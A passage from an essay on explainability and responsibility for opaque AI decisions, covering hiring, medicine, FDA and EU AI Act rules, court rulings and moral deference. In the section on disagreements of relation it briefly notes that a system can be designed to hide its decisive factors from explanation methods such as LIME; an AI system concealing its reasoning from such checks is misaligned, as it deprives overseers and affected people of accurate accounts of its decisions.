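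Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell whether he or the system is right. His own reasons are good but not conclusive, so he cannot simply dismiss its recommendation. Baum and colleagues hold that his choice is therefore arbitrary, whatever he decides. He wants to hire the best person but cannot tell which choice would achieve that, and he would have the same difficulty if he wanted to damage the company by hiring the worst. They conclude that he isn't directly responsible for his decision. They also think an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it agrees with what he would have done anyway.

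Whether Herbert's choice is arbitrary depends on what he knows about how often he and the system are right. Suppose the question is whether April belongs on the shortlist, the system is right 85% of the time and Herbert 70%, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 25.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.30), and only Herbert is right in 10.5% (0.15 × 0.70), so the system is right in 71% of their disagreements. If Herbert knows this, his choice isn't arbitrary, because following the system is a sensible way to pursue his goal, even though his reason concerns the system and not April.

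In practice their errors won't be independent, because both read the same applications and will probably make some of the same mistakes. This doesn't weaken the case for following the system, which is right in two-thirds of disagreements if their errors overlap as little as possible and in all of them if the errors overlap as much as possible.

Agreement is also useful. If Herbert's errors and the system's are independent, they are right 93% of the time when they agree, so he can save his effort for the cases where they disagree.

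But suppose the system is right only 60% of the time about applicants like April, while Herbert is still right 70% of the time. The system alone is right in 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%, of cases, and Herbert alone in 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%. When they disagree, the system is right only 39% of the time (18/46), so Herbert should follow his own judgement.

Herbert couldn't tell this from the system's overall accuracy. If one applicant in ten is like April, the system can still be right 85% of the time overall by judging 88% of the others correctly. When Herbert and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is usually right only if it is more accurate than he is on cases of that kind.

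Baum and colleagues could reply that even if Herbert knows all these figures, he doesn't know whether he is wronging April. That is true, but an employer who relies on a former manager's reference doesn't know whether they are wronging the applicant either, because the manager may be prejudiced.

### An explanation or better statistics?

The arithmetic suggests that Herbert needs to know how often the system is right about applicants like April more than he needs an explanation. That can be hard to find out. If the company has checked the system's judgements of twenty such applicants and found twelve correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so Herbert cannot tell whether the system is better than he is. If it was right about sixty out of a hundred, the range is about 50% to just under 70%, which is barely enough to show that it is worse.

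A company finds out how well people do the job only if it hires them, so it rarely learns whether it was right to reject someone. It is also unclear which applicants April should be compared with to judge how accurate the system is for her. She is a Black woman who graduated from Yale and has worked abroad, and the system may be more accurate for Black women, Yale graduates or people who have worked abroad than for the other groups.

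An explanation sometimes settles the matter without statistics. If the system ranked April low because it recorded two years of experience when she has five, Herbert can check her application and correct the mistake. Baum and colleagues call this a *disagreement of fact*.

They also describe *disagreements of relation*, where both sides accept the same facts but give them different weights or roles. In one example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts Yale in April's favour, and it also treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, also stops counting Yale but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. The explanation "the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid a bribe" would be true, but Herbert couldn't tell from it whether the system counted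 the bribe against April or only stopped counting Yale in her favour. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to include the system's reasons, their strength and how they affect one another.

But Herbert can't check every reason by reading April's application. If the system ranked her low because people like her soon leave, he needs to know how many such people left and how soon. In that case, the explanation mainly tells him which statistics to ask for. The explanation also has to be accurate, and a system can be designed to hide what matters most to its decisions from explanation methods such as LIME.

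Herbert can also test the system himself by resubmitting April's application with a different name, or with a different university and postcode, and seeing whether her rank changes. If it rises when he changes only the name, he has good evidence of discrimination without knowing how the system works. He needs such evidence even if the system is very accurate. An employer who rejects someone because of her race wrongs her, even if the person he hires instead does the job well.

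### Three things April could ask

April could be asking Herbert for at least three different things:

- *Why did you rely on the system?* She wants to know his grounds for trusting it.
- *Why is the conclusion true?* She wants to know what makes other applicants better than her.
- *Why did this harm occur?* If the company rejected her unfairly, she wants to know what went wrong.

Herbert needs only justified belief to explain why he relied on the system. He can cite its accreditation, its record with similar applicants and the results of his own tests as reasons to trust it, without understanding why it ranked April as it did. But these reasons can be bad. If April asks whether anyone tested the system on Black women, Herbert wouldn't answer her question by saying that it has a certificate.

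Someone can be justified in believing a conclusion without being able to explain why it is true. Herbert may have excellent grounds for thinking that April is not one of the three best applicants and still not know why she isn't. If the system supplies reasons and he accepts them on its authority, he is like Pritchard's boy, who could repeat that faulty wiring had burned the house down without understanding how. If April asks whether another year of experience would have changed the result, Herbert has to ask the system.

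The explanation of a harm usually comes later, and other people may have to provide it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found several causes, including a faulty sensor that led the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The passengers' families could know this by relying on the investigators, without understanding flight control, but the investigators had to understand it. If a neural network had caused the harm, investigators might be able to show only that changing one input would have changed the result. Someone's justified belief beforehand that the system was reliable doesn't explain why it failed. Herbert can help by keeping a record of the information he gave the system, what it recommended and what he did.

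### What do people owe those affected?

Most discussions of responsibility concentrate on the agent, the person who acts. Coeckelbergh also considers the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility *patient*. He argues that an explanation helps Herbert know what he is doing, and that Herbert also owes one to April, who is entitled to reasons.

Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible and really give reasons, so an AI system needs only to be transparent enough to help them do so. They have to select what matters to the person asking, not recount everything that contributed to a decision, since nobody expects that in ordinary life. Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected what explanations they need. In high-frequency trading and some military systems, decisions come too fast for anyone to give reasons in time, and he thinks society should consider whether to allow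 so much automation there.

This leaves open whether it would be enough to explain why one relied on a system. Suppose a judge tells a prisoner that she kept him in prison because a system predicted that he would reoffend, and that its predictions are more accurate than those of judges. The prisoner can dispute the claim about accuracy, perhaps because the figures come from another country. But he could do more if he knew what the prediction was based on. If it was based partly on the conviction of another man with the same name, he could prove this, and the judge could correct the mistake.

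People have a good claim to know the grounds of a decision when they know facts about themselves that could change it. The law sometimes recognises such a claim. The claim is much weaker for a conclusion about the shape of a protein or the zeros of a function, because nobody affected has special information that would help correct it.

People are often wrong about why they decided something, so it may seem odd to demand reasons from them. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems.

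In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies that people who give a reason for a decision often commit themselves to acting on it later, as well as reporting why they decided. If a hiring manager tells an applicant that he rejected her because she lacked experience, he will tend to treat experience as important in later decisions, and his colleagues can hold him to it. His explanation may therefore help people predict his later decisions, even if it was wrong about the one he had just made. A method such as LIME doesn't help in this way, because its list of important features doesn't affect how the system ranks the next applicant. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent, not that it makes them better overall.

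If Peters is right, Herbert gives April little by passing on the system's reasons without a view on whether they are good, because this doesn't commit him to anything. He can make a commitment by explaining why he relies on the system. If he says he follows it because it judges applicants like her more accurately than he does, he ought to stop following it if that turns out to be false.

### Does taking responsibility require full understanding?

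In arguing that scientists rely blindly on opaque AI, Koskinen assumes that nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument that nobody fully understands. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, calls this requirement "an untenably strong condition". He proposes instead that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

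One of Peters's examples is the parent of a three-year-old boy. The parent often doesn't fully understand why the boy does what he does, and the boy's brain is more complex than any AI system. But if the boy damages someone's property, the parent is commonly liable. Another example is a researcher, who doesn't fully know the mental processes that led to her conclusions. If full understanding were necessary, she couldn't take responsibility for her own work, which Peters thinks is absurd. He also warns that the strong condition seems to absolve the companies that build opaque systems.

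The researcher is a convincing example, because we do hold researchers responsible for their conclusions. The parent is less convincing. A mother may have to pay for a window her son broke, but her neighbours will blame her only if she should have been watching him. So the parent example shows that people can be liable for what an opaque system does, but not that they deserve blame for it.

Peters's weaker condition also suits developers better than it suits Herbert, who didn't design the system and cannot retrain it. But he can watch for patterns in its recommendations, refuse to follow them, and take responsibility for doing so.

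### The handler and the dog

Soldiers may have to decide within seconds whether to trust a system they don't understand, and other people's lives may depend on the decision. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) suggests that soldiers should see themselves as *handlers* of such systems, like the handlers of combat dogs. A handler cannot see into his dog's mind, and the dog may act against his wishes. He trusts it because he has trained with it and has learned to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Anticipating its mistakes is part of his job, so he is responsible for what the dog does when he takes off its muzzle.

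Wood wants handlers to help train their AI systems, see what mistakes the systems make and try to trick or break the systems themselves. Wood also wants them to help the technicians find out what went wrong after a mission. This would give handlers some understanding of when a system is reliable, although it might not help them understand why a particular conclusion is true.

Wood acknowledges important differences between dogs and AI systems. A dog's mistake is limited to that dog, but many weapons may share the same AI system and make the same mistake. An AI system can also change faster than a dog. Developers may retrain it within weeks, and a handler who knew the old version well may not know the new one.

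Wood also relies heavily on handlers' "gut feelings", but he reports no experiment that tests them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and where they get enough practice and prompt feedback. A handler may have these conditions in ordinary situations but is unlikely to have them in rare ones, where the system may be most likely to fail.

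Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that by default a commander should not use an opaque AI system. But they treat judgement as a limited resource, which tiredness and too many decisions use up. Suppose a commander is coping with an enemy's advance but foresees that an attack on a second front would overwhelm her. She may then hand some tasks to an opaque system, if neither her subordinates nor a more predictable system can take them on. She should limit what it does, for example to firing only at incoming missiles.

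Setting sensible limits requires some idea of what mistakes the system might make and how serious they could be. Wood and Rebera hold that a commander without this minimal understanding should not use the system, and that her superiors should not leave that decision to her if she lacks the judgement to make it. They write that responsibility "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated".

They also suggest a way for a commander to check whether she delegates too much. If she has handed tasks to an opaque system, she should have used up almost all her capacity for judgement by the end of the day. Otherwise, she didn't need to hand them over. This seems too strict, because a commander who plans to use up all her capacity for judgement has none in reserve if the system goes wrong.

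### Accepting responsibility in advance

Wood's handlers accept responsibility for a system before they know what it will do. But nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to be. If Herbert signs a form saying he takes responsibility for every recommendation, that doesn't mean he knew about the bias against April.

A person can take on duties in advance. Herbert can undertake to test the system, keep records, stop using it if it fails, explain to applicants what happened and help to put it right. If he neglects these duties and April suffers as a result, he is to blame for the neglect. The epistemic condition doesn't excuse him, because he knew what he was supposed to do. If he carries them out and the system still harms her, he owes her an explanation and perhaps some help, but anger at him would be misplaced. In Shoemaker's terms, Herbert is answerable for the decision but not accountable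 for the harm.

He also has to know what he is taking on, including roughly how often the system is wrong, about whom, and what happens to them. He doesn't need to know why each recommendation is right. "I am using a system that is wrong about one applicant in seven, and that nobody has tested on Black women" is a morally important description of his action, and he could know it without knowing anything about how the system works. In the fuller version of the story, he already knows that such systems may have hidden biases. If he could easily have asked about the tests and didn't, April has a complaint against him, though a less serious one than if he had knowingly discriminated against her.

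This also weakens the claim that developers are blameless if they could not foresee April's rejection. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but people blame him for taking the risk. Similarly, developers who know they haven't tested a system on some group of people can foresee that it may fail that group, even if they can't foresee how.

Accepting responsibility becomes a formality when a person cannot carry out the duties that come with it. If Herbert has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read an application. If he has to justify himself when he rejects the system's advice but not when he follows it, he will soon learn to follow it. If the supplier keeps its test results secret, he cannot know what risk he is accepting.

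Herbert's signature then does little except give other people someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Baum and colleagues think one advantage of leaving the final decision to a person is that he is an obvious candidate for blame. That is an advantage only if he has the time and authority to act on the explanation they want him to have.

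Baum and colleagues accept that if self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, and a passenger would have no time to take over in an emergency, it may be right to use them even though nobody is morally responsible for a particular crash. The law could still require someone to compensate the victims, which seems fairer than blaming a passenger who had no time to act.

One practical way to test whether Herbert's acceptance is more than a formality is to ask him, before he starts, what would make him stop using the system. He might say he would stop if changing only the names on identical applications changed their ranking. He would also need the time to run that check and the authority to stop. If he has neither, the responsibility belongs with whoever chose the system and set his workload. Even if he has both, he answers only for his own part. As Peters notes, the way an AI system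 works results from choices by the people and companies that design, build and control it, and Herbert's signature doesn't relieve them of responsibility for those choices.

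## When do medicine and law accept that something works without knowing why?

Doctors were responsible for treatments they could not explain long before AI systems existed. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could see that it worked. But nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain.

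When an illness comes and goes by itself, finding out whether a drug works takes a controlled trial. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so that the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody has thought of. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 60 relapse on the placebo but only 35 on the drug. If the drug did nothing, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The researchers now know that the drug prevents relapses, but not how it does so or which patients it helped.

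### Lithium and anaesthetics

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had tried it because guinea pigs became placid when he injected them with it, though probably because the dose had made them ill. Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark tested lithium against a placebo in 1954, and later trials showed that it also prevents relapses in bipolar disorder. Lithium blocks several enzymes in nerve cells, including GSK-3, but researchers don't agree on which of these effects steadies mood.

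Doctors understand much better how the body gets rid of lithium. The kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, and they retain more of it when a patient is dehydrated or takes certain diuretics. That can be dangerous, because the helpful dose is not far below the poisonous one. A doctor can therefore warn a patient that a stomach upset or a new blood-pressure pill may raise his lithium level, although she can't tell him why lithium helps.

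Scientists can now partly explain how general anaesthetics work, though people often say that nobody knows. The Boston dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in public in 1846, and no trial was needed, because a patient sleeping through an operation was evidence enough. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it an animal needs. Scientists took this to mean that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes around nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, and researchers turned their attention to proteins. Propofol, the drug anaesthetists most often use to put people to sleep, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. Mice with one small change in the receptor for GABA are much harder to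 anaesthetise with propofol. Ketamine works mainly on a different receptor. Researchers still disagree about how such effects add up to a loss of consciousness.

Anaesthetists could set doses without knowing how the gases worked. Since the 1960s they have measured the strength of a gas by the concentration at which half of patients don't move when the surgeon makes the first cut. That concentration falls by about 6% for each decade of a patient's age. The mistaken theory about membranes did little harm because anaesthetists based their doses on measurements.

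### Accuracy before explanation

Other mistaken theories have done a lot of harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates.

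The philosopher Alex John London used these cases in 2019 to argue that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. He accepts that structural engineers should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors often don't have that knowledge. When a doctor judges how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, she relies on mental associations that nobody can inspect. London thinks an opaque AI system is not very different, with the advantage that people can test it on thousands of cases.

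Suppose 1,000 people have a disease. If an opaque system finds 90% of them and a readable one finds 85%, choosing the readable one means missing 50 more people. London thinks it is wrong to choose the readable one without good evidence of a benefit that outweighs the missed cases. He wants regulators to approve each system only for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific illnesses. Developers would have to test it on patients from different places, compare it with current practice in a trial, and keep checking it afterwards.

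Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a similar argument in 2021, applying Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism to medical algorithms. But they don't think that a good reason to believe an algorithm's result is always enough reason to act on it. A doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm that classifies a tumour as malignant, and still have to work out with a frail patient of ninety whether he would be better off without surgery.

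London discusses a difficult case for his own argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked people with asthma as safer than average. Fewer of them died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's predictions were correct for a different question, who would die *given the usual care*, and that developers must test a system on the exact decision people will use it for.

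This is a good rule, but a test on past patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care. The researchers found it because a simpler program, trained on the same records, produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. A trial in which the network decided whom to send home would also have revealed the problem, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk.

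### Fitting the advice to the patient

A doctor may have to treat a patient who is unlike the people in the trial. Because she knows how kidneys handle lithium, she can work out what a new pill will do to this patient. If an opaque system recommends a dose for a patient with a rare kidney disease, she may not be able to tell whether the dose accounts for the disease, so she can overrule the system but would be guessing whether she needs to.

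Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that London's charge of "lethal prejudice" may apply to preferring a more accurate system over a more interpretable one. Doctors may prefer a system they can interpret, and a more accurate one doesn't help patients if doctors won't use it. Hatherley and colleagues also think the doctors' preference may be justified, because the benefit to patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret a system's output. A trial could settle whether they are right in a particular hospital by comparing how patients fare when real doctors use each system, and London could accept either result.

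*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a paper in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, makes the more modest claim that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with an AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The experiments on reviews and exam questions give only limited support for the claim about accuracy, but doctors can at least check some explanations, for example by noticing that one relies on a misread test result.

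Patients also need reasons, because they have to decide whether to accept a treatment, but the reasons they need are often statistical. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. An obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, that there was a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. Montgomery needed to know about that risk and the option of a caesarean, which her doctor could have explained without a theory of how diabetes affects a baby's growth. Similarly, a doctor can meet this standard when prescribing lithium, even though its mechanism is not fully understood. Telling a patient only that a computer recommends surgery would not meet it, even if the computer is nearly always right,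 because the patient could not weigh the risks and benefits against his own wishes. To help him decide, the system would have to estimate what is likely to happen with and without surgery.

Blackman (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The difference is that a doctor who makes the final decision can take into account information the system lacks.

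### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Under a law of 2016, a program that advises on treatment or diagnosis does not count if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
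3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A program that fails the test is still legal, but it is a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Either the doctor can examine the grounds for the advice, or the regulator can examine the evidence that the advice is good. The mole classifier fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs.

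The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the test. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old, and it isn't legally binding. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not its workings are secret.

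Most of this list would help a doctor judge whether the source is reliable. The FDA gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example of the general approach a developer might describe, so one could argue that a doctor can review the basis of a neural network's advice by reading about its training and tests. That seems a generous reading of the law, because she would learn whether to trust the system about patients like hers but might learn nothing about why it recommends this drug for this patient. The FDA does add that it helps a doctor to see how the logic was applied to the patient, for instance which of the patient's details matched a guideline.

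The FDA is stricter about time, because it doesn't think a doctor can review anything independently in an emergency, when people are also more prone to *automation bias*, or relying too much on a machine's suggestion. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from his weight, smoking and blood pressure may escape regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours will not. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency had previously treated urgency mainly as a matter for the third condition, and it still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA has become more relaxed about how many options software must offer. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, notes that software previously had to offer a list of options to escape regulation,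 but the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate.

Chatbots fit this scheme badly because nobody can test every question a doctor might ask them. In August the FDA (2026) invited comments on a "competency assessment" for medical devices that use generative AI, loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device would first take tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and its developer would then have to show that it works in real or realistic conditions. The agency has not committed to this plan. Adopting it would be a further step towards London's position, since a medical student who passes her exams doesn't have to prove that her reasoning is transparent, although she does have to give the examiners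 her reasons.

### Decisions about people

Herbert, who rejected April's job application on a system's advice, would have further duties if he worked in the European Union. The EU's AI Act classes systems used for hiring, credit and education, among others, as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design such systems so that a human overseer can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
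- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

An overseer could do all this without understanding why any particular conclusion is true. The list is close to what Wood expects of a soldier who handles an AI system.

Article 86 lets someone in April's position ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on her, and she must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so Herbert would have to tell April what the system recommended and what he made of it.

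An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has delayed many of these duties. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). These dates cover Article 14, but it is less clear when Article 86 applies. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the general application date of August 2026, except for provisions with dates of their own. The right in Article 86 may therefore already formally apply. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the high-risk rules have been delayed, so April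 might have difficulty using it before December 2027.

She may not need to wait, because EU data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. It told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

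The CJEU held that the agency must explain to CK, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the process, so that she can see which of her data it used and can contest the result. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year. But the CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people an explanation in such cases.

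The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Grimm uses this kind of what-if question to test for understanding. Suppose a company accepts anyone with a score of 60, and an applicant scores 52. The agency reruns her application and finds that she would have scored 53 with a higher salary and 61 at her previous address, so she now knows what to challenge. But the agency could get these figures from a neural network that none of its staff understands, and they would explain how the system reached its conclusion, not whether she would really have failed to pay. The Court also wanted the principles behind the score explained, and the figures might not help with that.

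The right mainly concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing. That could leave April out, since Herbert made the final decision. But *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, recounts an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. April's claim under data protection law therefore gets stronger the more Herbert defers to the system.

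### Why people who are judged are owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation on the basis of what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People spend much of their lives under institutions that have power over them and are hard to leave, such as employers, banks and courts. They need to know the rules in order to plan, and how the institution applied those rules to them in order to spot mistakes and hold it to account. A loan applicant, for example, can start paying on time if she learns that missed payments lower her score, and can have her file corrected if she learns that it contains someone else's missed payments.

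Somebody else could do some of this on April's behalf. An auditor with access to a thousand files is more likely than she is to discover that a system discriminates, but the auditor won't notice that April's file gets her experience wrong. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for mistakes of this kind and weaker for patterns across many people, which April couldn't see however well anyone explained her own case.

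Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain on power rather than on benefit to the individual. He calls some systems *automatic authorities* because they largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He thinks it matters who exercises power and how, as well as whether the results are good. Suppose a welfare agency's system stops payments only to people who are cheating. The public still can't tell from these correct results whether the agency is following the legislature's rules or its own. According to Lazar, those who run such a system owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether its power is legitimate. They would owe this even if no individual had a mistake to correct.

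Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Lazar and calls opacity a "legitimacy defect". He uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, for the widespread belief among people subject to a power that it is rightful. The psychologist Tom Tyler has found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when the authorities explain them. Abiri argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary if people can't see the reasons. He separates opacity due to complexity from opacity due to secrecy. CK seems to have faced the second kind, since the court's expert evidently thought there was a formula to hand over.

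Abiri would accept alternatives where explaining every output isn't feasible. An organisation could publish stable principles for what the system will and won't do, send people short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and let them ask for a review. These would be much easier to provide than an explanation of how a neural network works.

Basing the case on what people believe is a problem because a bad explanation can also make them accept a decision. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, think software for explaining AI is dangerous for this reason. They argue that the legal duty to give reasons improves decisions because a human official feels pressure to justify himself, and that it shows respect because one person is addressing another. A program feels no such pressure, they say, and its explanations do little to help someone challenge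 a decision but are very good at making people trust the system. The high ratings people gave one-sided arguments in the exam experiment also suggest that bad explanations can win trust. Lazar's version avoids the problem better than Abiri's, since a reasonable person would want to know whether the reasons were true.

### Exceptions in both directions

On the whole, medicine accepts treatments that work even when nobody knows the mechanism, while the law requires reasons when somebody is judged or governed. One explanation is that a patient and her doctor want the same thing and she can refuse the treatment, whereas CK and the credit agency wanted different things and she had no say in the assessment. Another is that a trial can establish whether lithium prevents relapses, but a test of accuracy cannot establish whether it is fair to count someone's address against them.

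The law accepts opaque instruments for some purposes. A court can convict a driver on speed camera evidence even if the driver has no idea how radar works. This is a limited exception, because the speed limit is public and the camera only measures a speed that other instruments could check. If a machine issued fines for "dangerous driving" without disclosing what it counted as dangerous, its accuracy in predicting crashes would be a weak justification for the fines.

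Juries are a more serious exception. In England and the United States, they convict people of murder without giving reasons. The law relies on other safeguards, such as the judge's public instructions and the possibility of appeal. These somewhat resemble Abiri's substitutes for explanations.

American courts have also disagreed about secret algorithms. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, although the company that produced it kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. A year later, a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district, because they had no way to check the secretly calculated scores that could get them fired. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores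 they couldn't verify.

In medicine, understanding sometimes takes the place of a trial. Manufacturers change the flu vaccine most years to match the strains in circulation, and there is no time to test whether each new version prevents illness. Regulators approve it because they know how such vaccines work and what has changed. Nobody could justify a new mood stabiliser this way by its similarity to lithium, because nobody knows which of lithium's properties make it work.

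A medical prediction can also become a judgement about a person. A doctor who uses the pneumonia network to decide which patients to watch more closely needs it to be accurate. If the hospital uses it to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, a trial might show that the policy saves lives, but the other patient's family could still ask what counted against him.

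## Does it matter if the conclusion is a moral one?

A hospital that gives its last intensive care bed to the patient more likely to survive relies on both a prediction and a moral judgement that the chance of survival should count most. An AI system could supply that judgement too. Alison Hills, who proposed the list of six abilities involved in understanding why, has an example that is easy to adapt to AI. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to worry that it may be wrong. Instead of thinking about it further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

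Suppose Eleanor asks an AI system instead. Thoughtful people have agreed with nearly all its past moral judgements, and it tells her that eating meat is wrong. She can't see why, but she trusts its judgement and stops eating meat.

### Why it seems worse than trusting someone about facts

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) uses the term *pure moral testimony* for a moral statement given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Few people would object if someone trusted a friend about whether animals can suffer, or listened to the friend's arguments and weighed them. But many philosophers think that an adult shouldn't simply take someone's word that eating animals is wrong. According to *A plea for moral deference*, they have called this "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

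Most of them make exceptions for children, and for adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who was committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. She thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

Hills argues that we can't explain the unease about Eleanor by saying there are no moral truths for her to learn, because someone who believed that should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who are uneasy about Eleanor want her to make up her own mind.

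The unease also grows with time. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, imagines being told how far arctic foxes range, and also that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction. Nobody will mind if, twenty years later, he still believes the first claim only because he was told it, but if the same is true of the second, he seems to have failed to make the belief his own. He concludes that we should presume against moral deference, but urgency or a lack of time can override the presumption. On this view, Eleanor may take the system's word today if she goes on to think about the question herself.

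### Acting for the right reasons

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but Hills thinks his action, although right, lacks *moral worth*. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the reasons that make it right, but he is acting on what somebody told him.

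If eating meat is wrong, it may be because animals suffer on farms, or because it is wrong to kill them. But Eleanor stopped because the system told her to. If it had told her that meat was fine, she would have gone on eating it, even though the animals would have suffered just as much.

She also can't apply the conclusion to new cases. Suppose a friend offers her venison from a wild deer that died instantly. She may accept the venison if eating meat is wrong because of suffering on farms, but not if it is wrong because killing animals is wrong. She doesn't know which reason is right, so she has to ask the system again.

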